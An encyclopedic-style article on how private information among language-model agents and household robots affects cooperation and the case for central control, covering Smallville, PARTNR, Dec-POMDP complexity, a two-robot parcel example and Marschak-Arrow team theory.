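# Private information between agents in simulated worlds and robot teams, and its effect on cooperation and central control

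## How agents in one world come to know different things

Information asymmetry occurs when agents that affect one another know different things. In the textbook case, the seller of a used car knows about a faulty gearbox and the buyer does not. Information asymmetry also occurs among computer programs that share a simulated town and robots that tidy the same house, but there an engineer largely decides which agent knows what. The engineer can let all the agents read one another's records or keep the records separate. That decision affects how well the agents work together and whether it makes sense to put one decision-maker in charge of them all.

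Most agents in this literature are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model repeatedly reads observations and chooses actions or messages. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides such an agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls tools and keeps track of state. The model by itself carries nothing over from one call to the next, so it can use only what it learned in training and what the harness puts in the prompt. When researchers write that an agent "knows" where a cup is, they mean that the cup's location is in a record that the agent's harness can show to the model. A data boundary is a limit, set by sensors, design or privacy rules, on which information each agent can read.

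### Where the differences come from

The most obvious source of difference is what each agent can sense. A camera in the kitchen does not record the bedroom, and a closed cabinet hides its contents from every agent. Memory also creates differences. Two agents can witness the same event and have different knowledge of it a day later because only one agent's program stored it and ranked it high enough to retrieve. Intentions are harder to observe than events. Two robots in the same room with identical maps can still go for the same cup, since neither map records the action the other robot's planner has just selected.

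Differences in ability affect agents' knowledge less directly. Being unable to wash dishes doesn't make a robot know less about them, but the robot then depends on a partner who can. It needs to know where that partner is and whether it has finished, which a self-sufficient robot could ignore. An agent that could not open drawers would also never find out what is in them. Rules about whose data an agent may read can keep a fact from it even when that fact is stored on the same computer. For example, a household assistant may hold one resident's calendar but not be allowed to show it to another resident's assistant.

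An engineer can often change one of these differences without affecting the others. For example, agents with more cameras still can't see each other's intentions, and they won't learn what is in an unopened cabinet by sharing their plans. What an experiment measures therefore depends on which differences the experimenters left in place, and the description of the experiment doesn't always make this clear.

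### A town of separate memories

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a two-dimensional town in the style of The Sims with 25 characters. One model, the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, generates the behaviour of all 25. The characters differ only because the surrounding program puts different text into each one's prompt.

The researchers wrote a paragraph describing each character. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper with a wife, Mei, and a son, Eddy, and names two neighbours he knows of but has not met. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as a memory, so the characters know different things before the simulation begins. The researchers also gave some characters information more private than a job or a family. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, starts out intending to hold a Valentine's Day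 party, and Maria Lopez starts with a secret crush on Klaus Mueller.

A central server runs the town. It tracks every character's location, current action and the object they are using, so it holds a complete description of the world. The characters never receive this full description. At each time step, the server sends each character's memory information about only the agents and objects within a preset visual range.

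In an example from Park and colleagues, John is home early from work when Eddy, a music student, takes a short walk at 4:56 pm. Eddy is in John's visual range, so John's memory stream, the running list of everything he has perceived, gets a sentence saying that he saw Eddy walking. A character on the other side of town gets no such entry. Each entry contains its text, the time it was created and the time it was last used.

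The stream soon outgrows what fits in a prompt, and the program has to select. It scores every memory on three quantities:

- Recency falls by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. After a day about 89% of it is left, after a week about 43%.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the memory enters the stream. Cleaning up a room earned a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8.
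- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the situation at hand. The program turns both texts into vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

The program rescales each of the three quantities to run from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight, and puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as will fit. A memory left out of the prompt has no effect on the character's decision, just as if the event had happened out of sight, although the record still exists. Park and colleagues count failures to retrieve the relevant memory among the most common errors in their town.

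In John's case, the program searches his stream for his relationship with Eddy and anything connected with what Eddy is doing. It gets back a short summary: Eddy is John's son, has been working on a composition for a class, and likes to walk around the garden when he is thinking about music. The program combines this summary with John's character, the time and the observation in a prompt to have the model choose whether John should react or carry on with his plan for the day. The model outputs that John could ask about the composition, and the program rewrites John's plan from that moment onward.

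The program keeps the two characters' memories separate during the conversation. It writes John's opening line using John's memories. It writes Eddy's reply using only the words spoken so far and Eddy's own memories, which describe John as a caring father who takes an interest in schoolwork. Eddy answers that the walks clear his head and give him inspiration. Information passes between the characters only through conversations like this one and through what they see one another do. News of Isabella's party also spreads through conversation.

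Small differences between characters' memories can grow into different opinions of the same people, because the program has the model draw general conclusions from those memories. It does this whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The model uses the character's latest hundred memories, and the program stores its conclusions, which Park and colleagues call reflections, as new memories. When a user asks Klaus whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he picks his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang if the program gives the model only raw observations, because those record many passing encounters with Wolfgang. If the model also has reflections about Klaus's and Maria's devotion to research, he picks Maria.

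Each character also has its own map, stored as a tree (the town contains areas, and areas contain objects). At the start, the map covers the character's home, workplace and the shops it often visits, and the program extends it when the character enters somewhere new. Once the character leaves an area, the entry for it can go out of date and stay that way until the character returns, so agents with separate records can hold false beliefs as well as incomplete ones. If a user of the simulation sets Isabella's stove to "burning" while she is making breakfast, she notices the next moment and turns it off. A character who saw the stove yesterday and is now elsewhere keeps the old entry.

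### A household and its maps

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) presents 100,000 household tasks, described in ordinary language and set in 60 simulated homes, for a simulated human and a simulated Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Both can explore rooms, open and close furniture, and pick things up and put them down. Only the human can clean, fill, pour, or switch appliances on and off. If the task is "Let's wash the dishes before putting them in shelves", the robot can carry the dishes to the sink and back, but the human must wash them.

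In the standard set-up, the language model that plans for an agent reads a text description of a world graph, which is the agent's stored record of rooms, furniture, objects and their relations. The house is at the top of the graph, with the rooms below it, then the furniture in each room, then the movable objects and the agents themselves. Each entry also has a position and, where it applies, a condition such as clean or dirty.

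Under what Chang and colleagues call partial observability, the graph starts with all the rooms and furniture but no objects. A sample prompt lists the rooms and furniture, including four bedrooms and a kitchen with its counters and cabinets, and ends with "No objects found yet". The model picks a room to explore, and the agent goes from one piece of furniture to another. When its sensors detect an object, the software looks up in the simulator which piece of furniture holds it and attaches the object there in the graph. Actions also change the graph. When an agent sets a cup down on a table, the software immediately moves the cup to the table in the graph, because the next camera image might miss it.

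The software restricts the model's output to commands about things in the agent's current graph. A robot that has not yet found the vase therefore cannot issue the command to pick it up, even as a guess.

These world graphs seem to be largely shared. Chang and colleagues write that both agents build a world graph, and their appendix adds that the sensors and actions of both agents update it. A sample log is consistent with this. An agent with no objects on its list explores the living room, and its next prompt lists toy fruit in a bedroom, a laptop cover in the laundry room, and a cup and a vase in the kitchen. The agent may have glimpsed some of these on its way, but a partner's cameras explain the list more easily. If that reading is right, the human and the robot share most of what they sense, and mainly their intentions stay private. Separate planners must each predict what the other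 agent will do, whereas a single planner chooses both agents' actions. Comparing the two arrangements in this household would then mainly measure the harm from private plans, and much less the harm from private observations.

Chang and colleagues also ran versions with smaller changes to what each planner knows. In one, the planner can call a tool that returns a summary of its partner's actions, which the standard planner lacks. Another uses a smaller model that they trained on successful runs, whose prompt includes the partner's previous actions but not the reasoning behind them. Under full observability, the simulator updates the graph at every frame with the true position of every object, so two separate planners have the same map but still do not know each other's next move.

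*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) extends the PARTNR household to include private observations in the strict sense. The robot and a humanoid each keep a graph that the other cannot read. A room does not appear in an agent's graph until the agent visits it, and the contents of a closed container do not appear until the agent sees them. The two planners share a message channel and whatever both agents can observe in the same space.

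Suppose the robot begins in the kitchen and opens a cabinet with a cup inside. Its graph gains a branch from kitchen to cabinet to cup. The humanoid is in a bedroom, and its graph contains a bed and a lamp but no kitchen. The task is to fill the cup, which only the humanoid can do, but only the robot has found the cup. The humanoid can search the house, which takes time, or the robot can send a message. Their graphs can disagree again if the robot later carries the cup to another room unseen, because the humanoid's graph keeps the old location until the humanoid looks again or is told of the move.

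### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper whose journal version dates from 2002, define it for $m$ agents by the following parts:

- a finite set $S$ of states of the world, one of which is the starting state;
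- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $a^i$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \ldots, a^m)$, the chance that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take these actions together;
- for each agent $i$, a finite set $\Omega^i$ of observations, with probabilities $O(o^1, \ldots, o^m \mid a^1, \ldots, a^m, s')$ that the agents receive these particular observations after the move;
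- a single reward $R(s, a^1, \ldots, a^m)$, which the whole team shares.

A local policy is a rule that picks an agent's action from that agent's own history:

$$\delta^i : (o^i_1, o^i_2, \ldots, o^i_t) \mapsto a^i .$$

The state $s$ and the other agents' observations do not appear on the left. A message from a partner counts as part of what agent $i$ observes, and sending one counts as an action. A joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent, and the team's problem is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. Control is decentralised when agents act by local policies. A central controller instead receives all the agents' observations and chooses all their actions.

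Bernstein and colleagues assume that a single planner, who knows the whole model, computes every agent's policy in advance. "Decentralised" describes how the policies are carried out, with each agent applying its own policy to what it alone observes. Their motivating example is a pair of robots that push a box together. Communicating takes time away from pushing, so the planner has to decide what each robot should do between messages, when that robot has only its own sensors to go by.

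Bernstein and colleagues call a problem a decentralised Markov decision process if the agents' combined observations always determine the state, even if no single agent's observations do. This special case matters in the parcel example below.

The household with private graphs fits the model well. The state is the true position and condition of everything in the house, and the reward is progress on the task. A language-model planner implements a local policy, though it works from a summary of its history (the current graph and some recent actions) rather than the full history. Smallville fits less well because it has no shared reward. Its characters have local policies, and the memory stream is close to a literal record of $o^i_1, \ldots, o^i_t$, but each character pursues goals based on its own description and memories.

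### Shared goals and mixed motives

Whether agents want the same thing changes what private information does to them. In a survey of language-model agents, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat an agent's payoff as a weighted average of two gains:

$$\text{payoff}_i = \alpha_i s_i + (1-\alpha_i) g .$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward from the agents' combined actions, $g$ is the group's reward, and the weight $\alpha_i$ ranges from 0 to 1. If $\alpha_i$ is zero for every agent, they all share the same goal, as in the Dec-POMDP. If the weights are strictly between 0 and 1, the agents have mixed motives, meaning that their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Hao and colleagues think most realistic settings involve mixed motives.

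Game theorists represent an agent's private knowledge as its "type", which other agents can only guess at. In a team with a shared goal, an agent has no reason to misreport its type, but it may still fail to share a fact because messages take time or because it does not realise the fact is worth sending. When agents have mixed motives, one may gain by staying silent or sending a false report, so adding a communication channel does not guarantee that they will share true information.

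In the conversations that Park and colleagues print, Tom Moreno gives two other agents different impressions of what he thinks of Sam Moore. When Sam tells Tom that he is running for mayor, Tom calls it great news. In another conversation, Tom tells Isabella that he does not like Sam and considers him out of touch. The model may simply be inconsistent, and nothing in the record points to deliberate tact. Still, an agent that had only heard Tom talk to Sam would hold a wrong belief about Tom's vote, and more talk between Tom and Sam would not necessarily correct it.

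### Two robots and two parcels

How much can private information cost a team whose goal is fully shared? A small example gives an exact answer.

Two robots must each deliver a parcel by one of two routes, 0 or 1. Each parcel is heavy with probability one half, independently of the other, and each robot can tell only whether its own is heavy. If both parcels are heavy, the robots must take different routes, perhaps because each route has a bridge that cannot bear both loads. Otherwise, they must take the same route. The robots may agree on any rule beforehand, but they cannot communicate once they have lifted their parcels.

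Physicists call this problem the CHSH game, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni, 2026) analyses it as a team problem in which two decision-makers have asymmetric information and a common goal.

Leave randomness aside at first. A local policy for robot 1 is then only two numbers, the route $a_0$ that it takes with a light parcel and the route $a_1$ that it takes with a heavy one. Let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the same for robot 2. Two routes are equal when their sum is 0 modulo 2 (an even number) and different when it is 1 (an odd number). To succeed in all four cases, the robots would have to satisfy four conditions:

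| Robot 1's parcel | Robot 2's parcel | Routes must be | Condition (modulo 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | light | the same | $a_0 + b_0 = 0$ |
| light | heavy | the same | $a_0 + b_1 = 0$ |
| heavy | light | the same | $a_1 + b_0 = 0$ |
| heavy | heavy | different | $a_1 + b_1 = 1$ |

When the four conditions are added together, each of the four numbers occurs exactly twice on the left, so the left side is 0 modulo 2, but the right side is 1. No choice of routes can therefore satisfy all four conditions, and every pair of policies fails in at least one case. Each case has probability 1/4, so no pair succeeds more than 3/4 of the time. The robots reach 3/4 by always taking route 0, which fails only when both parcels are heavy.

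Random choices do not get around this. A robot that flips a coin is picking among policies of the kind just described, and so are two robots that both consult a coin they flipped together beforehand. Their success rate is an average of rates none of which exceeds 3/4. (With a shared pair of entangled quantum particles the rate can rise to about 85%, which is why physicists care about the game, but household robots do not carry any.)

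A central controller that sees both parcels never fails. It always sends robot 1 along route 0, and it sends robot 2 along route 1 exactly when both parcels are heavy. This is the special case in which the two observations together determine the state. The team as a whole therefore has all the information it needs, and the robots fail a quarter of the time without the controller entirely because that information is divided between them.

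A single one-bit message works just as well. Robot 1 reports whether its parcel is heavy and takes route 0. Robot 2 then takes route 1 if both parcels are heavy and route 0 otherwise. They succeed every time, although robot 1 learns nothing about robot 2's parcel. This asymmetry does no harm because robot 2, the only one whose choice depends on both parcels, knows about both, and because the robots fixed in advance what each would do.

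An unreliable message can still help. Suppose it arrives reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. A reversed message misleads robot 2 only if robot 2's own parcel is heavy, so the team succeeds with probability $1 - \varepsilon/2$. An error rate of one in ten lowers the probability of success by five percentage points. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$ the message carries no information, and the probability of success falls back to 3/4.

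The failure rate also depends on the probability $p$ that each parcel is heavy. The robots can choose a rule that fails only in the least likely of the four cases, so their failure rate is the smaller of $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$. For $p = 0.1$, that is 1%. Private information causes the most failures at even odds, when each robot is least able to guess what the other is holding.

A robot can learn what its partner knows by watching it instead of talking to it. Suppose robot 1 chooses first, in view of robot 2, and takes route 1 exactly when its parcel is heavy. Robot 2 can then infer the weight from the route. It takes the other route if both parcels are heavy and the same route otherwise, and again the robots never fail. Baruah and colleagues call the pattern of who knows what in a team its information structure, and they call the structure dynamic when one player's action can affect what another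 observes. The first player's action then has a dual effect, because it contributes to the result and also determines how much the second player can infer. An action that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other. This conflict doesn't arise with the parcels, since either route is equally good for robot 1 on its own. If route 1 were twice as long, robot 1 would have to travel farther to show its partner that its parcel was heavy.

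The example also simplifies communication by assuming that both robots know from the start which bit is missing and what to do with it. A robot in a furnished house may have seen fifty things that its partner has not, with no way of knowing which of them the partner's next move depends on.

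## The case for pooling information under one controller

Robots that share a goal have no reason to keep facts from one another. On this view, any difference in what they know is a communication defect that engineers should fix. The most thorough fix is to send every observation to a central controller.

Pooling information never lowers the best result a team can achieve. A controller that receives the observations of two robots can run their best pair of local policies itself and issue the same commands, so it can do at least as well as they would separately. It can sometimes do better, as with the two parcels, where it raises the success rate from 3/4 to 1. Pooling also makes the team's best result much easier to compute.

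### Why separate observations make planning hard

Computer scientists classify problems by how much time or memory a solution takes as the problem's description gets longer. The problem here is to decide, given a full description of the team's world, whether any joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least $K$ within $T$ steps. Its difficulty depends on who observes what:

- For one agent that sees the whole state, the problem is P-complete. Algorithms can solve problems in P in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length.
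- For one agent with partial observations, it is PSPACE-complete. Problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory, but they may take exponential time.
- For two or more agents with separate observations, it is NEXP-complete. For problems in NEXP, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and merely writing the solution down may take that long.

"Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as anything else in it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the two single-agent results in 1987, and Bernstein and colleagues proved the result for teams, for horizons shorter than the number of states. It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm for the team problem can exist. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst case to take doubly exponential time, compared with exponential time for a single planner. (Nobody has proved that PSPACE and NEXP differ,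 so the gap between one planner and two is a strong expectation rather than a theorem.)

Part of the difficulty is the number of policies. A local policy must give an action for every history its robot might have. Suppose a robot gets one yes-or-no observation before each action and always has two actions to choose from. Over three steps it has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible histories, and so $2^{14}$ = 16,384 local policies. Over ten steps it has 2,046 possible histories, and the number of policies has 616 digits. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, a paper first published in 2004, put the number of local policies for agent $i$ at

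$$|A_i|^{|\Omega_i|^T},$$

where $|A_i|$ is the number of its actions and $|\Omega_i|$ the number of its possible observations.

A controller that receives both robots' observations has even more policies to choose from, so the number of policies alone doesn't explain the gap. The controller never has to list them, because after any history it can compute its belief state, the probability of each state of the world given everything observed so far. The best action depends only on those probabilities and the number of steps left. The controller can therefore explore one possible future at a time, keep the best value it has found, and reuse the memory for the next.

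Two separate robots share no belief state. Whether robot 1 should search the kitchen depends on what robot 2 will do, which depends on observations that robot 1 doesn't have. Each entry in robot 1's policy has to suit all the entries in robot 2's policy that might apply at that moment, and each of those has to suit other entries in robot 1's, so the planner must choose both policies together as a whole. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey, attributes the jump in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state.

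Bernstein and colleagues prove their result by turning a tiling puzzle, already known to be NEXP-complete, into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of square tile can cover an $n$-by-$n$ floor, starting from a particular type in the top-left corner, so that only permitted types are next to each other. In the game, the environment picks two squares at random, one bit at a time, and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if the answers break a rule, for example if the agents name different tiles for the same square or a forbidden pair for neighbouring squares.

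The agents are certain never to lose a point only if both answer from the same complete, legal tiling of the floor. Forty random bits are enough to pick two squares on a floor of 1,024 by 1,024, so a game of about forty steps can require the planner to find a legal arrangement of more than a million tiles. A controller that saw both squares would only have to name two tiles that fit together.

### What free communication changes

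*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) adds messages to the model. At every step, each agent makes an observation, sends a message, reads the other agents' messages and then acts. In the case relevant here, there is no penalty for sending messages, and they arrive instantly and without errors.

Pynadath and Tambe prove that no communication policy does better than reporting every observation in full. Suppose a team uses some other policy, perhaps one that involves silence or even lies. If its members switch to full reports, each can still work out what the old messages would have been and act on them as before, so the team does no worse.

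Once the agents report everything, they all have the same history. Together they are then equivalent to one planner whose observation is the list of all their observations and whose action is the list of all their actions. The table shows how hard it is to find the best policy under each arrangement.

| Messages | Combined observations reveal the state | Combined observations leave the state uncertain |
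|---|---|---|
| None | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| At a price | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Free | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Free reports make planning easier without reducing the team's reward. Pynadath and Tambe point out that cutting off all the sensors also makes planning easier, but the team would then earn less.

The proof requires pooled information but not a central machine. If every robot has all the reports and runs the same deterministic planning method, each can compute the joint plan and carry out its own part. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two planners with identical prompts can produce plans that clash. A single controller avoids this by writing one plan for everyone.

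Some teams don't need to pool information. Goldman and Zilberstein consider two rovers on Mars that have to meet at their lander. If each rover knows its own position, neither affects the other's movement or sensing, and every move carries the same penalty, each should take its quickest route. Finding the best policy without messages is then P-complete.

The results also concern perfect planning, which is infeasible in any real house. Twenty objects that can each be in ten places have $10^{20}$ arrangements, so even an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states would take too long. A language-model controller writes a plausible plan instead of computing the best one, and it may overlook a fact in a long prompt. The argument that more information never hurts is therefore a reason to try pooling with such a controller, but it doesn't guarantee that pooling will work.

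### Free, instant and truthful

The reduction to one planner depends on messages being instant, truthful and free of any penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein note that messages may carry a penalty because they use bandwidth, take computation and might inform competitors. With such a penalty, the worst case is as hard as having no messages, because the penalty may be so high that the agents should stay silent. Advocates of pooling can accept this, since the worst case reveals little about problems where the penalty is small. Pynadath and Tambe note that their reduction holds wherever full reporting is the best policy.

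When full reporting is too expensive, an agent can weigh up each report separately. STEAM, a teamwork program that Tambe introduced in 1997, does this when an agent finds out that the team has reached its goal. The agent sends the news if

$$\tau \, C_{mt} > C_c ,$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, $C_{mt}$ is the cost if they haven't, and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. Suppose a robot has put away the last cup, and there is a 20% chance that its partner will waste ten steps looking for more. The expected waste is two steps, so a message that takes one step is worth sending. If the chance is 5%, the expected waste is half a step and the robot should stay silent.

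Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM sends too many messages in a significant range of settings. Their exact test for whether to send a given message takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Deciding which messages to skip can therefore use more resources than sending them all.

Both papers assume that messages arrive immediately. If every report instead takes $d$ steps to arrive, the agents share everything up to $d$ steps ago, but each also has $d$ newer observations that the others haven't received. Separate planners again need an action for every possible sequence of these private observations. With yes-or-no observations, there are four possible sequences for a delay of two steps and 1,024 for a delay of ten.

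A central controller keeps its computational advantage despite the delay, because it is still one planner with one history. But that history is $d$ steps old, so the controller may send a robot to fetch a cup that someone has since moved. In the parcel example, even an accurate report cannot help if it reaches robot 2 after it has chosen its route, and the success rate stays at 3/4. If robot 2 waited for the report, the team would always succeed but would deliver later.

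Unreliable delivery is worse than a known delay. In Pynadath and Tambe's model, every message becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If messages can get lost, a robot that announces "I'll take the kitchen" can't be sure that its partner will stay out. The partner can acknowledge the message, but the acknowledgement may get lost too.

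Lying is the smallest of these worries in a team with one shared reward, since Pynadath and Tambe proved that it never helps. But honest reports can still be wrong. In the household with private graphs, *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* classifies the objects named in messages by which robot has seen them, and one category is for objects that neither has seen. Such an object may be a guess about what the robots will find or something the language model made up. If a controller copies it into a shared record, the error spreads to every robot's orders.

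The proof also requires messages that can carry a whole observation. Goldman and Zilberstein show that if all messages carry the same penalty and the combined observations reveal the state, agents can do no better than send their observations, so promises and instructions add nothing. If longer messages carry a larger penalty, it may be better to send a summary, such as one coordinate of a robot's position instead of two. A controller that reads summaries no longer has everything the robots observed, so it is no longer guaranteed to match every pair of local policies.

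### One planner for several robots

*Long-Horizon Planning for Multi-Agent Robots in Partially Observable Environments* (Nayak, Morrison Orozco and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaMAR, a planning program that comes close to full reporting. LLaMAR controls robots in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. One process reads all the robots' partial views and chooses all their actions, which the robots carry out in step. Reports arrive instantly and take none of the robots' time.

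At each decision, the controller receives a camera image from every robot, a list of the objects in each image, and each robot's position and orientation. It also receives lists of open and finished subtasks and a joint memory, which is a running text about what the robots have seen and tried. The simulator indicates whether each action succeeded but gives no reason for failures.

The controller calls a language model in four roles, and the robots have no plans or memories of their own. Suppose two robots, Alice and Bob, have to put groceries in the fridge. The Planner lists subtasks, such as moving the tomato to the fridge. The Actor chooses an action for each robot, such as having Alice pick up the tomato while Bob goes to the lettuce. It also updates the joint memory. If Alice fails to grasp the tomato, the Corrector examines the images and may suggest moving closer. The Verifier decides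 which subtasks are finished.

*LLaMAR* (2024) gives each robot a 90-degree field of view and a visibility limit of 1.5 metres. The controller combines these views but never receives the simulator's full record of the room, so pooling can't reveal an object that no robot has in view. The language model often failed to send the robots to look for objects they had not yet seen, because it wrongly treated further exploration as unnecessary.

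Nayak and colleagues tested LLaMAR on MAP-THOR, their benchmark of 45 household tasks, each set in five floor plans. Some tasks name every object, while others are as vague as "clear the floor". With two robots and the model GPT-4V, LLaMAR completed 66% of its runs (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%). Four simpler central planners completed between 11% and 34%. CoELA, the only program in the test that gives each robot its own planner, completed 25%.

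Nayak and colleagues partly blame CoELA's result on its decentralised decisions. But CoELA did better than two of the four central planners, even though they had handicapped it by removing a filter that kept its list of possible actions short. LLaMAR's Actor alone had a success rate of only 33%, although it also received all the robots' views. Adding the other three roles doubled that rate without giving the controller a wider view of the room. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much pooling contributed. It was also a mild test of information asymmetry, since the robots shared a single room and each could soon see what the other had seen.

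LLaMAR's success rate rose from 37% with one robot to 70% with three, then fell to 62% with five. Nayak and colleagues attribute the drop to crowding, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that it may be chance. In a more spacious search-and-rescue simulation, success rose from 28% with one agent to 74% with five.

### An allocator that reads what each robot has learned

A controller can also pool knowledge without choosing every action. In *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (Murata, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), two identical robots are confined to separate floors of a simulated two-floor house with five rooms per floor. Each robot visits every room on its floor 30 times and builds a table of the probability of finding each object in each room. The language model GPT-4 receives both tables and the user's request, splits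 the request into errands and assigns each to a robot.

Suppose the user wants an apple and a banana for a smoothie. The downstairs robot's table gives a 73% probability that the apple is in the kitchen, and the upstairs robot's table gives 67% that the banana is in the parents' bedroom. The downstairs robot would not find the banana in the kitchen, although common sense would suggest looking for both fruits there.

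GPT-4 assigned 47 of 50 test requests correctly when it had the tables and 26 when it didn't. Random assignment got 28 right. For objects in unexpected places, GPT-4 without the tables relied on common sense and got three of ten right, while random assignment got six. An assignment counted as correct if it went to the robot that had learned about the object, so the test didn't measure whether the robots fetched anything or how long they took.

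The allocator never receives the robots' images, floor maps or routes. Each row of a table adds up to 1 across the rooms of one floor, so it shows which room is likely if the object is on that floor, but not how likely the object is to be on that floor at all. This did little harm in the test because each of the 24 objects appeared in only one robot's table. If both robots had seen apples, the tables wouldn't show which robot had seen them more often.

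After the assignment, each robot plans and acts in its own loop, and the allocator doesn't reassign errands if a robot breaks down. Murata and colleagues ran the system on two real robots at the RoboCup competition, with the request "Get ready for a field trip." One robot picked up a bag that blocked its front safety sensors, and it went into an emergency stop it could not recover from. The other robot delivered its items, but the system could not reassign the bag to it.

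### Old news and short reports

In both systems, reports lose detail and go out of date. LLaMAR's memory reduces images to sentences, and the retrieval system reduces 150 room visits to a few numbers per object. Whoever designs the report has to guess which details will matter. If the format has no place for a cracked handle, the controller will have no record that a cup is unsafe to fill, even if the robot beside it has a clear picture of the crack. If there is a 5% chance each minute that someone moves a cup, an accurate report of its location has only a 60% chance of still being correct after ten minutes. More frequent and more detailed reports would help, but they use more bandwidth and make the controller's prompt longer.

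Defenders of central control can reply that most reports would contain nothing new, so a robot needs to send one only when something unexpected happens. *RobotFleet* (Gupta, Asbery and colleagues, 2025) describes a central planner that works roughly this way. The planner's record of the world is a list of short statements, such as "The kitchen has 2 cups." A robot tries a failed task up to three times before it asks for a new plan, and it can also report a discovery that changes the plan.

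In one demonstration, two real robots had to find a cup and bring it to the hallway. A robot with an arm searched the kitchen, while a robot without one found the cup in the living room. It reported this to the central planner, which sent the other robot to fetch the cup. Gupta and colleagues had assigned the searches by hand so that the robot without an arm would find the cup first, and they steered the arm by remote control. The demonstration therefore shows how such a report can change a plan, but not how reliably robots would recognise what to report.

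In principle, robots can report only surprises without losing any information. If the controller can predict exactly what a robot will observe, the robot's silence confirms the prediction. But a robot with a dead battery or a broken radio is also silent, so working robots need to send a regular signal. Each robot must also judge what the controller would not predict, which may differ from what its own records would not predict. For example, a robot that passes a cup on the same shelf every day may not report it, even if the controller has no record of where the cup is and is about to send another robot to search the house for it.

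## The case for separate decisions under rules fixed in advance

Supporters of separate decisions argue that some knowledge is too local, too bulky or too short-lived to send, so a team should agree on rules beforehand and let each agent apply them to what it observes. If a wet glass starts to slip from a robot's gripper, it will hit the floor before the robot can report the slip and receive an order. A robot that has to work out which facts its controller lacks will also sometimes fail to report the one that matters, and it would not need to report that fact if it could act on it directly. These supporters can accept that a controller with every observation would do at least as well, but they doubt that the observations will arrive complete and in time.

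Economists had the same argument about whole economies. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a central board could not plan an economy well because much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. The statistics a board receives combine goods that differ in location and quality, but a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

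Hayek thought that people need more than local knowledge, because they also have to fit their decisions to everyone else's. In a market, they do this by watching prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Two robots that tidy a house have no prices to guide them, but unlike Hayek's traders they share a single goal, so an engineer can design their rules together.

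### Teams with one payoff

The economist Jacob Marschak began the formal study of such groups, and he and Roy Radner developed it into what economists call team theory. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, started from a particularly simple form of organisation. The members of a team share one payoff but receive different information. Before any of it arrives, they choose a rule $\delta^i$ for each member so as to maximise

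$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,u\big(x, \delta^1(y^1), \ldots, \delta^n(y^n)\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is the unknown state of the world, $y^i$ is what member $i$ observes and $u$ is the shared payoff. This is roughly a Dec-POMDP that lasts a single step.

*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) works through an example in which several managers each control one resource. Suppose there are two managers, one with bread and one with cheese. A sandwich takes a unit of each and is worth 1. A unit of bread or cheese sold separately is worth 0.3. Each manager has between 0 and 10 units, with every amount equally likely, and neither knows how much the other has. Each must decide how much to send to the sandwich kitchen and how much to sell separately.

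With full information, both managers would send an amount equal to the smaller supply, since bread without cheese is wasted in the kitchen. Arrow proved that without full information, each manager's best rule is to send everything up to a fixed ceiling and sell the rest. The best ceiling is the same for both, and with these numbers it is 4 units.

In any best set of rules, each member's rule must be the best one given the others' rules. Otherwise, the team could raise its payoff by changing that rule alone. Control theorists call rules that meet this condition person-by-person optimal. The idea is close to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

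The ceiling of 4 passes, but so do many worse ones. The bread manager gains from sending one more unit only if the probability that the cheese manager has sent enough to match it is above 0.3. If the cheese manager never sends more than 2 units, a third unit of bread is certain to be wasted, so the bread manager's best ceiling is also 2. The same reasoning applies in the other direction. Every common ceiling from 0 to 7 is person-by-person optimal, although the payoffs differ a good deal:

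| Rule | Expected gain over selling everything separately |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling of 2 | 0.55 |
| Ceiling of 4 | 0.69 |
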